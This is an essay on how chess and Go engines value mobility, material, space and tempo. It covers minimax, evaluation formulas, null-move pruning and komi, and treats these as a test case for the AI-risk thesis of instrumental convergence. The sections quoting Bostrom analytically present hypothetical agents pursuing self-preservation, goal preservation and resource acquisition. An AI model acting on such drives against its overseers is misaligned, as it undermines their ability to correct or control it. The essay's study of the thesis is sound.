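# Mobility, tempo and option value in game engines as a case of instrumental convergence

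## How a game engine chooses a move, and what "convergent" means

A game engine is a computer program that plays a board game such as chess or Go. Given a position, it returns a move. Its only aim is to win, yet strong engines regularly choose moves that gain other things, such as room for their pieces, extra material, the right to move next, or a choice that can wait until later. This resembles instrumental convergence, a thesis from writing on the risks of artificial intelligence. It holds that agents with very different ultimate aims would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because survival and resources are useful for almost anything. Chess programs look like an example that anyone can inspect, but how good an example they are depends on how an engine chooses a move and on what exactly the thesis means.

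### The game tree

In any chess position with White to move, each legal move leads to a new position where Black has legal moves, and so on down every line of play until checkmate, stalemate or another drawing rule ends the game. These positions and the moves that link them form the game tree. A single move by one player is a ply, so a White move and Black's reply make two plies. A position in which the game is over is terminal. The rules determine its result, which is conventionally scored as +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win.

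In principle, an engine could choose its moves by working backwards from the terminal positions, where the result is known. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) pointed out that chess has no hidden information and no element of chance beyond the draw for colours, so every position must be a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with correct play. Working backwards would show which. A few games have a shortcut. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation on the pile sizes in binary separates the winning positions from the losing ones, and a machine that performs it plays perfectly.

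Nobody has found such a shortcut for chess, and the backwards calculation is far too long. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand ways to play one White move and one Black reply. Over a game of about 40 such pairs, that makes 10^120 lines of play. He wrote that at one line per microsecond the first move would take over 10^90 years, though the division in fact gives about 10^106. Faster hardware makes little difference. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that Stockfish, the open-source engine that now tops the engine championships, examined 70 million positions per second in its tests. At seventy times Shannon's assumed rate, the calculation would still take over 10^104 years.

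### Evaluation and minimax

So an engine has to stop its search before the end of the game. The positions where it stops are called leaves, and since the rules assign no score to an unfinished game, the engine scores them with an evaluation function. Shannon's illustrative version totals each side's points and subtracts Black's total from White's. A side gets 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, and a tenth of a point for each legal move, and loses half a point for each weak pawn. Shannon wrote that such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity", and that one can probably find a counterexample to any of them.

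The minimax procedure turns leaf scores into a move. Suppose material is level, White has only two moves, and Black has two replies to each. Move A is a queen capturing a defended rook. White is a rook up if Black fails to recapture, but has given a queen for a rook if Black recaptures. Move B is a quiet developing move that keeps material level and leaves White with three more legal moves than Black after one reply and one more after the other. With Shannon's weights, the four leaves score as follows.

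| White's move | Leaf after Black's first reply | Leaf after Black's second reply | Value passed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: queen takes rook | +5 | −4 | −4 |
| B: quiet move | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Black, who gains when the score falls, will choose the lower number in each row, so move A is worth −4 and move B +0.1. White plays B because its value is higher. With more plies, the engine still takes the minimum at Black's turns and the maximum at White's, working back up to the position on the board. Alpha-beta pruning saves much of this work. Once an engine has found that B guarantees +0.1 and that Black can answer A with a reply worth −4, it can drop A, because Black's other replies could only lower A's value. In this small tree, White would choose B on material even without the mobility term. If two quiet moves left material and pawn structure the same, the tenths of a point for mobility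 would decide between them, although neither player's goal includes mobility.

In the same example, an engine that looked only one ply ahead would score move A at +5 and give away its queen, because the recapture lies beyond its search horizon. Shannon saw this problem and proposed evaluating only settled positions, with no exchange in progress. Modern engines do much the same by following captures and checks to their end before they evaluate. Their searches still have a horizon, but it is further away. According to the Stockfish developers' FAQ, a search of every move would get no deeper than about 8 plies, maybe 10. Stockfish goes much deeper by discarding over nine tenths of the moves. At high depths, version 15.1 followed an average of about 1.5 moves per ply. Because of this pruning, Stockfish sometimes overlooks a short mate that a plain minimax search would have found.

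However deep an engine searches, the score it gets for a move is an estimate. Levene and Fenner point out in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees with Random Leaf Values* that if the evaluation function returned the true value of a position, a search of one ply would be enough. Engines evaluate material, mobility and other features only because they don't have the true value.

### Monte Carlo search and learned evaluations

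This recipe suited Go badly, because a typical position has about 180 legal moves and nobody had a simple sum of piece values that worked. In 2006 Rémi Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, and separately Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, introduced a method that can do without an evaluation function. The 2021 review *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, by Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, divides the method into four phases, which the program repeats for as long as it has time. It follows promising moves down the stored part of the tree (selection), adds a new position at the edge, plays the game out from there with random moves, and adds the result to the running average of every move along the path. At the end it plays the move with the best average. Averages can differ from minimax values and make a blunder look best. In the small tree above,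 if simulations went equally to both replies, the queen blunder (move A) would average +0.5 and the quiet move +0.2. But the selection phase steers simulations towards replies that have done well for the player making them. Once nine in ten of the simulations through move A go to the recapture, move A's average has fallen to −3.1. Coulom's own method of combining results passes gradually from averaging to minimax as simulations accumulate.

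The other large change was to let a neural network learn the evaluation. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues described, starts with random parameters and plays against itself. Each game ends in a result of −1, 0 or +1, and training moves the network's estimate for each position in the game closer to that result. AlphaZero uses a Monte Carlo search in which the network's estimate replaces the random playout. Its programmers supplied the rules, some encoding choices and a cap on game length, but no piece values, mobility term or other chess knowledge. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search, but in 2020 its developers added a small network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains. Version 16.1 dropped the hand-written evaluation altogether. For the current version, 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802*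 (2026) dates to 5 September 2026, the developers used hundreds of billions of training positions, all rescored with a strong network from the Leela project, another neural chess engine.

A score of +1 used to mean an advantage of one pawn. Since version 15.1, Stockfish has scaled its scores so that +1 means a 50 per cent chance of beating an equally strong opponent. The score now refers directly to the result of the game, and whatever weight the network gives to a pawn or an open line is implicit in its parameters and can be found only by experiment.

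### One final goal, many means

A final goal is sought for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is sought because it helps to reach another goal. An engine's final goal is the result of the game, but where it is found differs between programs. In AlphaZero, it is the number the network is trained to predict. Shannon's function expresses it by giving the king 200 points, so that checkmate always outweighs everything else in the sum. In Stockfish, part of it lies outside the program, in a testing system called Fishtest, where the developers run thousands of games to see whether a proposed change makes the engine stronger. An idea about rooks or pawn structure was included in the old hand-written evaluation because it won games there.

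Material, mobility, king safety and pawn structure are all instrumental in this sense, as is clearest when engines give them up for something better. Shannon remarked that his machine would readily sacrifice a queen for checkmate, provided that the whole combination fell within its computing limits. *Instrumental convergence*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that a chess program needs no drive to protect its pawns, though someone watching it keep them might infer one. The program chooses whatever is most likely to lead to checkmate, which usually means keeping its pawns and sometimes means giving one up.

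Strong engines play as if pawns were only a means to winning, but hand-written engines contain a separate line of code that scores pawns. Within the search, this pawn term is harmless because a forced mate overrides it. At the search's depth limit, nothing does, so an engine of Shannon's type will take a pawn now over an attack that wins two plies beyond that limit. Its programmer meant the pawn term as a means, but the program treats it as the thing to maximise in positions at the edge of the search. Longer searches and better evaluations shrink the difference, and AlphaZero has no pawn term.

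### Convergence across positions and across goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the instrumental convergence thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own reasoning, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He argues that even an agent whose final goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to gather a great deal of matter and energy.

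The definition covers both goals and situations, but a chess engine varies only the situation, since its goal is always to win. If an engine wins more games when its evaluation adds points for mobility, that is evidence that, in most positions, mobility helps a player who is trying to win. This is convergence across positions. Bostrom's thesis also claims convergence across goals, meaning that the same few things help whichever goal one picks, and this is its startling part. A quantity can help in most positions for one goal without helping with most other goals.

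The usual quantities, such as material and king safety, do not help with every aim. Suppose White wants the game to end as soon as possible, whatever the result, and resignation does not count. The ideal opening is then 1. f3 e5 2. g4 Qh4 mate, which Shannon gives while illustrating how a strategy might be worse than random. Extra material would not have ended the game sooner, and a safe king would have delayed the end. This one case does not refute the thesis because, as Arbital notes, convergence claims are about most goals, not all. It does show that a convergence claim requires a count of the goals a quantity helps with, which games played to win cannot provide, however many there are.

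Chess also makes mobility look more valuable than it would in most settings, because one side's loss is the other's gain. Levene and Fenner, whose work replaces the evaluation with random numbers, base their account of good play on what they call the mobility assumption: a move is better the more it restricts the opponent's choices and the less it restricts one's own later ones. They find this reasonable for Othello as well as chess. If there is no opponent, or the players' aims don't conflict, there is no longer an obvious reason to restrict anyone else's moves, whether or not it is still useful to have more moves oneself.

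Evidence that mobility helps with winning may still carry over to other goals to some extent. "Winning" covers an enormous number of final positions, and the checkmate within reach changes from one middlegame to the next, so a quantity that helps in nearly all middlegames already serves many distinct targets. At least some of that usefulness would probably survive a change of aim. It is unclear how much, because the same rules define all of those targets and the same opponent resists them. Measuring it requires either games that keep the rules and change the aim, or a mathematical argument that covers many aims at once, as the power-seeking theorems do. Either approach has to compare keeping moves available with the alternatives. As Arbital points out, showing that something would help with a goal is too weak, since paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco also helps one get there.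 Mobility is convergent across goals only if the best way of pursuing most aims involves keeping moves available when the player is free to do anything else instead.

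## Mobility, material and space in hand-written evaluations

For most of the history of computer chess, programmers chose by hand which features of a position an engine should value and gave each one a weight measured in pawns. Mobility was one of these features from the start. GNU's *Evaluation function*, a page from the manual of the engine GNU Chess, lists it second, after material.

### Shannon's formula on a real position

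With Δ for White's count minus Black's, Shannon's evaluation function is

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3ΔB + 3ΔN + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for three kinds of weak pawn: doubled pawns (two on one file), backward pawns (fallen behind their neighbours and no longer protected by them) and isolated pawns (no friendly pawn on an adjoining file). M stands for legal moves.

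Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on a8 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. White's rook has 12 moves along the open d-file and the first rank, the king has 2 and the pawns have 6, for a total of 20. Black's rook has only 5 moves because its own a-pawn blocks the a-file. The king has 2 and the pawns have 8, for a total of 15.

| Term | White | Black | Contribution to f(P) |
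|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pawns | 3 | 4 | −1.0 |
| Isolated pawns | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Legal moves | 20 | 15 | +0.5 |
| Total | | | 0 |

Black is a pawn ahead, but the position scores exactly 0 because Black's extra pawn is isolated and White's rook is more active. This result depends on the weights of 0.5 and 0.1, which Shannon described as rough estimates. Lowering the mobility weight from 0.1 to 0.05 changes the score to −0.25.

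In an appendix, Shannon explained that the function should capture advantages likely to outlast the lines the machine calculates, and that the weights should be set by experiment. Besides mobility, the appendix has a heading for "commitments, attacks and options". A piece that has to guard something is committed and so less free, and an attack can give a player the option of exchanging pieces. So from the beginning, programmers had the idea of scoring choices as well as moves.

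### How Stockfish counted mobility and space

Shannon's mobility term counts all legal moves equally. Moving a queen to a square where a pawn can take it counts as much as moving a rook to an open file, and a piece's tenth move adds as much as its first. Stockfish's developers spent years refining this part of their hand-written evaluation before a neural network replaced it. *SF wiki exploration*, a post on the chess site Lichess, quotes their estimate that the old evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker when they deleted it in August 2023. With a gap that size, the stronger player scores about 80 per cent of the points.

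Stockfish's late hand-written evaluations counted the squares a piece attacked within a "mobility area". This area excluded squares attacked by enemy pawns and squares occupied by one's own king, queen, pieces shielding the king, and pawns that were blocked or had barely advanced. A square occupied by one's own knight or bishop did count, so defending a piece earned the same credit as being able to move to an empty square. If a white knight on d2 can move to six squares and Black puts a pawn on d5, the knight still has six legal moves, so Shannon's count does not change. Stockfish's count would fall to four because the pawn attacks c4 and e4.

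The program then looked the count up in a table for that type of piece. Knights, bishops, rooks and queens each had their own table, with one column of scores for the middlegame and one for the endgame. These are the entries for a knight that attacks up to seven squares, in internal units where a pawn was worth about 125 in the middlegame and 210 in the endgame.

| Squares attacked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
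|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlegame | −62 | −53 | −12 | −4 | +3 | +13 | +22 | +28 |
| Endgame | −81 | −56 | −31 | −16 | +5 | +11 | +17 | +20 |

In the middlegame, a knight's mobility score rises by 41 units when it goes from one square to two. That is nearly as much as the 45 units it gains going from two squares to eight, the most a knight can attack, where the score is +33. The scores change from negative to positive between three squares and four. The knight's basic material value already accounts for an ordinary amount of mobility, and the table adjusts that value when the knight has more or less.

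The mobility bonus for rooks rose much faster in the endgame column than in the middlegame one. A rook attacking 14 squares received about 60 units in the middlegame and about 170 in the endgame, when fewer pieces can block it or defend against it. The program blended the two columns according to how many pieces remained, so the weight of mobility shifted gradually as pieces were exchanged.

Stockfish scored space in a separate term. For each side, it counted the squares on the four central files, from that side's second rank to its fourth, that held none of the side's own pawns and that no enemy pawn attacked. Such a square counted twice if it lay up to three squares behind one of the side's own pawns and no enemy piece attacked it. The program multiplied the total by the square of a weight that grew with the number of pieces and pawns the side still had. The term had no endgame value, and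 it dropped out altogether once the players had exchanged enough pieces. The developers designed it this way because room behind the pawns is useful to a side that has many pieces to place there.

### Mobility in master games

The case for these terms began with counts from master play. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the English version of his 1946 dissertation, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot (1978) counted the legal moves in 350 positions, mostly from a collection of Siegbert Tarrasch's games. A player has 20 legal moves at the start, about 40 around move 17, and about 20 again by move 65. The average over whole games is about 32, and Shannon took his estimate of 30 from de Groot's data. De Groot did not compare winners with losers in these counts. Around move 23, half of all positions had between 32 and 43 legal moves, so a lead of eight or ten moves over the opponent is large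 for that stage of the game.

Eliot Slater's *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950) compared the mobility of winners and losers, which de Groot had not done. The games came from five master tournaments and two matches, beginning with St Petersburg 1914. In the 78 games that ended in a win by move 40, the winners had more legal moves on average than the losers, and the gap grew as the game went on.

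Winners often have more pieces too, so Slater then studied 380 games in which neither side had won material by move 20. He measured White's advantage in legal moves at that point as M, on a scale from −1 to +1. For games with a similar M, he subtracted Black's wins from White's and divided by the number of games. The results fell near the line 0.086 + 1.658M, where 0.086 is White's small edge when the two sides are equally mobile.

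Slater also measured the value of a pawn by the same measure. White averaged +0.27 when a pawn up at move 20 and −0.21 when a pawn down. His two findings can be compared with Shannon's guess that ten moves equal a pawn. Suppose M is the difference between the players' numbers of legal moves divided by their total, the natural way to get a scale with those limits, and that this total is 80. The line then implies that a pawn is worth nine extra moves to White and about fourteen to Black, with Shannon's ten between them.

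Mobility was a much weaker predictor of single games. Slater ranked games by M, predicted their results from the ranking, and scored the errors. Random ranking would give 89 error points per hundred games, which matches a penalty of one point for mistaking a win for a draw and two for mistaking a win for a loss. Ranking by M reduced the total to 63, and adding material reduced it to 55. He estimated that the judgements of Alexander Alekhine, a world champion who annotated many of the games, would have given about 40.

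Slater thought that mobility might replace several of the features on Shannon's list, because many of the things chess players talk about seemed to be different names for mobility. He measured space as the number of squares in the opponent's half that a player could deny the opponent for at least a move, and this measure had a correlation of 0.83 with mobility. He also pointed out that checkmate leaves the loser with no legal moves. Stalemate does too, but it is a draw, so taking away the opponent's last legal move wins only if their king is in check.

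Dap Hartmann (1987) repeated the exercise with a computer and a much larger sample. He took 62,965 positions from grandmaster games and compared the winners' average with the losers' on ten features that chess programs use. A second part dealt with mobility, and Levene and Fenner summarise it as showing a strong correlation between the number of choices a player had per move and the share of games won. They add that neither Hartmann nor his predecessors tested whether keeping mobility high over several consecutive moves correlated with winning. Hartmann warned that his method could show that a feature was relevant but could not reliably rank the features by importance. Gomboc, Marsland and Buro (2004), in *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, report that in a later paper he found material by far the most important feature, contributing about as much as all the others combined.

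Barthelemy (2023), in *Statistical analysis of chess games*, found the same pattern in more recent play. In 2,977 games from the 2021 world championships in rapid and blitz chess, the winner generally ended with more legal moves. In games that Black won, White typically led in mobility until about the 30th ply, when Black overtook White. Barthelemy attributed the winners' extra moves to having more pieces or, at a high level, where material is usually equal, to placing them better.

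### Correlation and cause

*Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, by MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing, records how the audience questioned what followed from Slater's paper when he presented it in 1950. Alan Turing accepted that mobility was a useful measure of who stood better in normal play, but denied that a player should therefore try to maximise it. He said one might as well study the laundry of successful men and conclude that the way to get ahead was to "send a large number of shirts to the wash each week".

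The opening moves show what he meant. After 1. e4 e5, White can bring out a knight with 2. Nf3 or the queen with 2. Qh5. If White could move again at once, the knight move would leave 27 legal moves and the queen move 39. The queen also pins Black's f-pawn and leaves Black with 26 replies instead of 29. The mobility term alone in Shannon's formula would score the queen move at +1.3 and the knight move at −0.2. Strong players nearly always prefer the knight, because Black can defend the e-pawn with one developing move and then gain time by attacking the queen with others. Master games therefore contain little evidence about what happens to players who chase legal moves in this way.

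The correlation has other possible sources. A stronger player will often develop pieces faster, which increases their number of legal moves by move 15, and will also calculate better, which may decide the game at move 35. Winning can also reduce the loser's mobility. In de Groot's sample, players in check had fewer than four legal moves on average, so a winning attack cuts the loser's count whatever made the attack possible. Slater's comparison of games with level material rules out only the explanation that the winner had more pieces.

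Slater replied to Turing that an advantage in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of a strategic advantage. This is evidence against the idea that the strategic advantage comes first and produces the mobility, but good play could still produce both. F. L. Stumpers, another discussant, cited Alekhine's Defence as a counterexample. Masters had taken up the opening in the 1920s, although Black's knight moves about the board in it without adding to Black's mobility. The article *Challenging that Mobility is Fundamental* later accepted that every common definition of mobility correlated strongly with winning, but disputed that mobility was fundamental.

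Engine matches, like those Stockfish's developers ran on Fishtest, offer better evidence because the programmer can change one thing and leave everything else the same. If a version with a mobility term reliably beats an otherwise identical version without one, the term caused the extra wins. Copying strong players is a poor substitute for such matches. Gomboc and colleagues recount that the team behind Deep Thought, the forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue, adjusted their program's weights to match the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games, but found that agreeing more often with grandmasters was "not really the same thing" as playing more strongly.

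Such a match shows only that scoring mobility at the leaves of a search, and adding it to material, king safety and other terms, helps an engine estimate who will win. It does not show that a player with more moves wins because of them. For working out which quantities are worth seeking on the way to a win, though, a tested engine term is much stronger evidence than an average from master games.

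### Material as stored mobility

White starts the game with 20 legal moves, 16 by pawns and 4 by knights. The queen, rooks and bishops cannot move. An evaluation that counted only present moves would give no value to a rook on its starting square and no penalty for losing it. Material can be thought of as a measure of future mobility. The five points that programmers give a rook stand largely for the moves it will have once the files open, which may be thirty plies away and beyond the search.

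If that is right, a piece's value should rise with its average number of moves. On an empty board, a rook has 14 moves from any square. A bishop has between 7 and 13, with an average of 8.75, and a knight has between 2 and 8, with an average of 5.25. The queen moves like a rook and a bishop combined, so its average is 22.75.

Pieces in the way limit how far bishops, rooks and queens can move, but knights jump over them. *A Better Way to Calculate Mobility*, by the chess variant designer Ralph Betza on The Chess Variant Pages, corrects mobility counts for this. With 20.3 pieces on the board, a square is empty with probability 0.68, and a rook can reach a square three steps away only if both squares in between are empty. Averaged over the board, the rook has 7.88 moves and the bishop 5.81. The table compares both counts, scaled so that a rook is worth 5, with the conventional piece values and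 with those that *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) estimated from games AlphaZero played against itself.

| Piece | Moves, empty board | Scaled | Moves, 20.3 pieces | Scaled | Conventional worth | AlphaZero games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 5.25 | 1.9 | 5.25 | 3.3 | 3 | 3.05 |
| Bishop | 8.75 | 3.1 | 5.81 | 3.7 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Rook | 14 | 5 | 7.88 | 5 | 5 | 5.63 |
| Queen | 22.75 | 8.1 | 13.69 | 8.7 | 9 | 9.5 |

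The empty-board count estimates the bishop's value well and the queen's fairly well, but it badly undervalues the knight. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) also finds a regular link between mobility and value, except for the knight and bishop. Its explanation is that a knight in the centre always has its eight moves, while a bishop rarely gets its full range before the endgame. The crowded-board count removes most of the discrepancy. But Betza chose 0.68 because it gave the right answers, and he warned readers not to suppose that exact piece values could now be calculated simply.

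Both counts put the queen at exactly a rook plus a bishop, whereas players and estimates from AlphaZero's games put it higher. This is probably because one piece that can attack in eight directions from a single square is worth more than two pieces that share the same moves. Pawns fit worst, because a pawn averages a little over one move on an empty board, which would make it worth about 0.4 on the same scale rather than 1. Most of a pawn's value comes from its chance of reaching the far side and becoming a queen, so that value mainly reflects the queen's mobility. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* notes that rule changes affecting how freely the pieces move also change how much they are worth.

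A fixed piece value is an average, and the same piece can be worth far more in one position than in another. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) defined a piece's value in a position as the change in Stockfish's evaluation when the piece is removed. They calculated this for about 12 million pieces in grandmaster games and trained a network to predict it. One of their examples is a black bishop on g7, a common post on the long diagonal. The network valued the bishop at 4.5 pawns when a chain of white pawns blocked the diagonal, and at 9.5 when the diagonal was open and the bishop took part in an attack. A simpler network that was given only the type of piece and its square valued both bishops at 5.4. The network that was given the whole board was wrong by about 0.65 pawns on average, so a difference of five pawns is well outside its usual error. Hand-written engines made the same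 kind of correction with their mobility tables, though on a much smaller scale.

### Liberties, territory and influence in Go

A mobility count of this kind would be of little use in Go. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and either player may play on any empty intersection apart from a few forbidden ones. Both sides therefore nearly always have almost the same number of legal moves, and they compete over which of those moves are good. Levene and Fenner describe Go's game tree as approximately level-regular, meaning that positions at the same depth have about the same number of continuations.

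A group's liberties, the empty points directly next to a stone or a connected group of stones, are the nearest thing in Go to the mobility of a single piece. A lone stone has four in the middle, three on the edge and two in the corner. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the group comes off the board. A group with only one liberty is much like a king in check, since its owner must usually respond at once or lose it. Liberties also measure time. Suppose a black group with five liberties and a white group with four have surrounded each other, with no liberties in common and no other way to escape. Even if White moves first, Black fills White's last liberty one move before White can fill Black's. If the counts are equal, whoever moves first wins.

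In Go, territory is the empty area that one player's stones enclose. Unlike anything in a chess evaluation, it is part of the score. A chess player who finishes with an extra rook gets nothing for the rook itself. Under Japanese rules, a Go player's score is territory plus captured stones, and under Chinese rules it is territory plus the player's own stones left on the board. But a Go program that plays only to win needs just enough territory to finish ahead, because a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty.

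Influence is the effect of stones on areas that neither side has yet enclosed. A wall of black stones facing an empty centre encloses nothing, but it makes the centre dangerous for White and promising for Black. In the late 1960s Albert Zobrist quantified influence in one of the first Go programs. The program gave each black stone +50, each white stone −50 and each empty point 0, then made four passes over the board. On each pass, every point gained 1 for each neighbour with a positive value and lost 1 for each neighbour with a negative one. A lone black stone therefore spreads positive values up to four steps away, which fade with distance, and where black and white stones face each other, their effects partly cancel. The resulting map shows where each side could expect to fight or build with an advantage, much as a space term in chess marks squares that a player's pieces can safely use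 later.

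## Tempo: what the right to move is worth

The same pieces on the same squares can be worth more to White when it is White's turn than when it is Black's. Chess players call one turn a tempo. A player gains a tempo by reaching a position one move sooner than expected and loses one by taking a move longer than necessary.

### The bonus for the side to move

Suppose a quiet opening move improves the mover's evaluation by 0.2 pawns. From the symmetrical starting position, a one-ply search returns +0.2 because only White has moved, and a two-ply search returns 0 because both sides have. The score keeps alternating at greater depths only because a different player moved last. Giving the side to move at the leaf a bonus of 0.1 pawns removes the swing, since odd depths now return 0.2 − 0.1 and even depths return 0 + 0.1. The bonus should therefore be half of what a move gains.

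According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Tempo*, some engines include the tempo bonus for this reason. It helps mainly in the opening and middlegame and can hurt in the endgame.

Programmers disagree about how large the bonus for having the move should be. In *Side to Move Bonus*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess, one contributor estimated that the first move is worth a third of a pawn, given that White usually scores about 55 per cent and assuming that each pawn of advantage adds 15 percentage points. He warned that an engine with a bonus that large starts dropping pawns. This is probably because lines in a search end at different depths. The same final position would score two-thirds of a pawn higher with the engine to move than with the opponent to move, which would make up for most of a lost pawn. In the same thread, Jan Brouwer reported that his engine Rotor used only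 0.05 pawns, roughly the value that gave the smallest search trees on a set of test positions. *Move-by-move dynamics of the advantage in chess matches reveals population-level learning* (2012) put the advantage of playing White at 0.14 pawns by averaging White's computed advantage over drawn games.

### Null-move pruning

Engines also use the value of a turn to avoid searching hopeless lines. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) states the method's assumption that the best move in every chess position is better than doing nothing. If so, a player who would be doing well enough after passing must also be doing well enough with the best move.

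Suppose an engine playing White has found a move that guarantees +0.1 and is now examining another. Three plies into that line it is Black's turn, Black is a rook up, and 10 plies of search remain. Ordinary alpha-beta pruning would search Black's replies to full depth until one held White to +0.1 or less, and then drop the line. With null-move pruning, it does this first:

1. It lets Black pass, which the rules forbid, so that White moves twice in a row.
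2. It searches the resulting position to 7 plies instead of 10. The pass uses up one ply, and the engine gives up two more to save time.
3. If White's best score is −3.8 even with the free move, Black is winning comfortably, and the engine drops the line.
4. If the free move wins back the rook and White's score is +0.4, the pass has proved nothing, and the engine searches Black's real moves as usual.

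An engine can't try passing when the side to move is in check, because the opponent would take the king. It also never passes twice in a row, because that would lead back to the same position with less search depth left.

With 30 moves per position and ideal move ordering, each ply multiplies the work of an alpha-beta search by about the square root of 30, so removing three plies divides the work by about 160. The number of extra plies given up is called R, and is 2 in the example. A larger R makes the search shallower, so it runs faster but misses more threats. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu searched 138 tactical test positions to a depth of 10 plies. With R = 1 their engine examined 11.0 billion positions and solved 71 of the tests, with R = 2 it examined 1.9 billion and solved 66, and with R = 3 it examined 0.9 billion and solved 65.

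In games, the extra depth is worth more than the missed threats. In *Null Move Pruning gives worse results* (2023), Rasmus Althoff reported that the method added 54 Elo points to his engine over 6,000 games at ten seconds a game, a score of about 58 per cent against the version without it. His engine already had two other ways of cutting unpromising moves. *Importance of Null Move Pruning* (2023), by the programmer of the engine Rustic, puts the gain at around 100 Elo if null-move pruning is the first such method an engine gets. Stockfish's developers are still adjusting their version of null-move pruning. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1819* (2026) lists a change that searches less deeply after a pass when the side to move is far ahead. In the longer of its two test runs, the new version won 53,879 games and lost 53,224 out of 205,800, a gain of about one Elo point.

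### Zugzwang

The assumption fails in some positions. With a white king on d6 and a white pawn on c7 against a lone black king on c8, White wins if Black has to move but only draws if White has to move. If it is Black's turn, the only legal move is Kb7, and White replies Kd7 and promotes the pawn on the next move. If it is White's turn, Kc6 leaves Black with no legal move, which is stalemate, and any other king move lets Black take the pawn. Whichever player is to move is in zugzwang (German for "compulsion to move"), meaning that they would be better off passing.

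If the pawn is back on c6 with White to move, pushing it to c7 is the only winning move. An engine that relied on null-move pruning would test the push by letting Black pass. White could then only draw, so the engine would score the push as no better than a draw for White and reject it if White already had a draw from another move. Searching deeper wouldn't help, because White still only draws if Black passes. As David-Tabibi and Netanyahu explain, the score after a pass is normally the least that the side to move can expect, but in zugzwang it is the most.

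Zugzwang is rare in middlegames because a player with many pieces nearly always has a harmless move. It is common in endgames with only kings and pawns, so most engines don't try a null move when the side to move has only a king and pawns. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, notes that zugzwang matters more in Othello, and that Othello programs either leave out null moves or use them differently.

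A second safeguard is to check the result. In David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's version, when a pass suggests that a line can be dropped, the engine first searches the real moves one ply less deeply than planned. If none of them is good enough, the engine treats the position as a zugzwang and searches it again at full depth. With R = 3, the engine searched 1.4 billion positions on the 138 tests and solved 71 of them, compared with 0.9 billion and 65 without the check. It then scored 68.5 out of 100 against a version with unchecked pruning and R = 2. The tests left out positions where a side had only a king and pawns, so most of the improvement on them came from threats that the shallow search had missed. Some engine programmers have since found that such checks gain nothing, or slightly weaken play, in games between programs. Stockfish still makes one when at least 16 plies remain.

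### The first move in chess and Go

The starting position gives a direct measure of what a turn is worth, because the two sides differ only in who moves first. In chess the usual measure is White's expected score, which counts a win as 1 and a draw as a half. In 739,769 games in the Chessgames.com database in 2015, White won 37.5 per cent, drew 34.9 per cent and lost 27.6 per cent, for a score of just under 55 per cent.

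Stronger play makes this advantage harder to see because more games are drawn. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), Stockfish played itself at three strength settings. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of games White won fell from 51.0 to 42.4 per cent, but White's expected score fell only from 53.4 to 51.8 per cent, assuming that two sets of games had equal draw rates. Among the strongest engines, White wins the few decisive games. *Fairer Chess* (2021) cites a championship final between Stockfish and Leela in which White won all 49 decisive games, though organisers of such matches choose the openings partly to avoid too many draws. Most strong players believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, the first move does not change the result of a perfectly played game, and White's 55 per cent measures how much harder Black's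 task is for players who make mistakes.

The size of the advantage also depends on the rules. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that White scored 57.5 per cent in 10,000 games that a strong program played against itself. The paper's explanation is that Black's king is exposed to a check on one diagonal that Black may not see coming. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* points out that in some games moving first could be a disadvantage.

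The value of the first move can be measured more finely in Go, because the result is a number of points. Black moves first, and White receives komi, a fixed number of points in compensation. The fair komi would make the game a tie with perfect play. Officials have adjusted komi by looking at results, as when Japan's professional association raised it from 5.5 to 6.5 in 2002 because Black was winning 51.9 per cent of games. Under Chinese rules it is normally 7.5.

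The programmer of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, posts online as lightvector, and in *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size* gave its estimates of Black's chances on the full board, in per cent:

| Komi | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese rules | 56 | 52 | 49 | 45 | 42 |
| Chinese rules | 55 | 56 | 56 | 49 | 41 |

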